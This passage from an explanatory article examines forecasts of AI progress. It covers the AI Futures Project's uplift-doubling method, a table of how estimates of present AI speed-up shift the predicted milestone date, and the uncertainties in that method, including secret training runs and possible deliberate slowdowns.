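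The inputs to AI are also harder to observe. Anyone could buy a chip and measure it, and firms published their production figures, but AI companies keep the size of their largest training runs secret. The AI Futures Project guessed that up to early 2026 no company had gone substantially beyond a model released in February 2025, but said it was extremely uncertain. The most capable models may be unreleased. According to Mowshowitz, someone looking only at public models could have argued that progress had continued at its old pace apart from one jump. METR's estimate of 1.9 depends partly on models that only Anthropic had.

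Then there is the possibility that AI speeds up its own improvement. The feedback loop that Albright described in computing ran over decades. The AI Futures Project's preferred forecasting method shows what a faster loop would do. It starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and assumes that the amount above 1 doubles at a steady rate. With present uplift u, a doubling time of d months and an uplift of U at the milestone, the wait is

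d × log₂((U − 1)/(u − 1)) months.

Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were a doubling time of five months and a milestone of 20. The next table keeps both estimates and changes only the starting value. Kokotajlo used a starting value of 2, and all three values in the table come from evidence he considered.

| Present uplift | Basis | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Bottom of the range in a METR study of developers | 44 months | Spring 2030 |
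| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average of Anthropic employees' own estimates | 13 months | September 2027 |

The first and last dates are nearly three years apart, although every row assumes the same trend, because the rows start from different estimates of how much AI speeds up work now. Forecasters of solar costs, by contrast, knew what a panel cost at the time. The first figure is probably too low, because developers who found AI most useful were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. The last is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much a tool helps them. In METR's earlier trial, developers took longer with AI than without it. By October 2026, staff using Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times faster, far more than the company's overall progress had sped up.

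The group also estimated the date from METR's task lengths and from company revenue, and was encouraged when all three methods gave similar answers. But the same three people chose the inputs, which weakens the agreement as evidence. They acknowledge that they may have been drawn towards their existing views, and one of them had seen the results of a simplified version before choosing some of his numbers.

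Finally, governments and companies may decide to slow AI down. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September 2026, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him. The AI Futures Project now makes its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as technically possible. Like the EIA's assumption that current laws will stay in place, this condition makes the forecasts harder to check. If companies slow down, nobody will be able to tell whether a forecast for 2027 would otherwise have been right.
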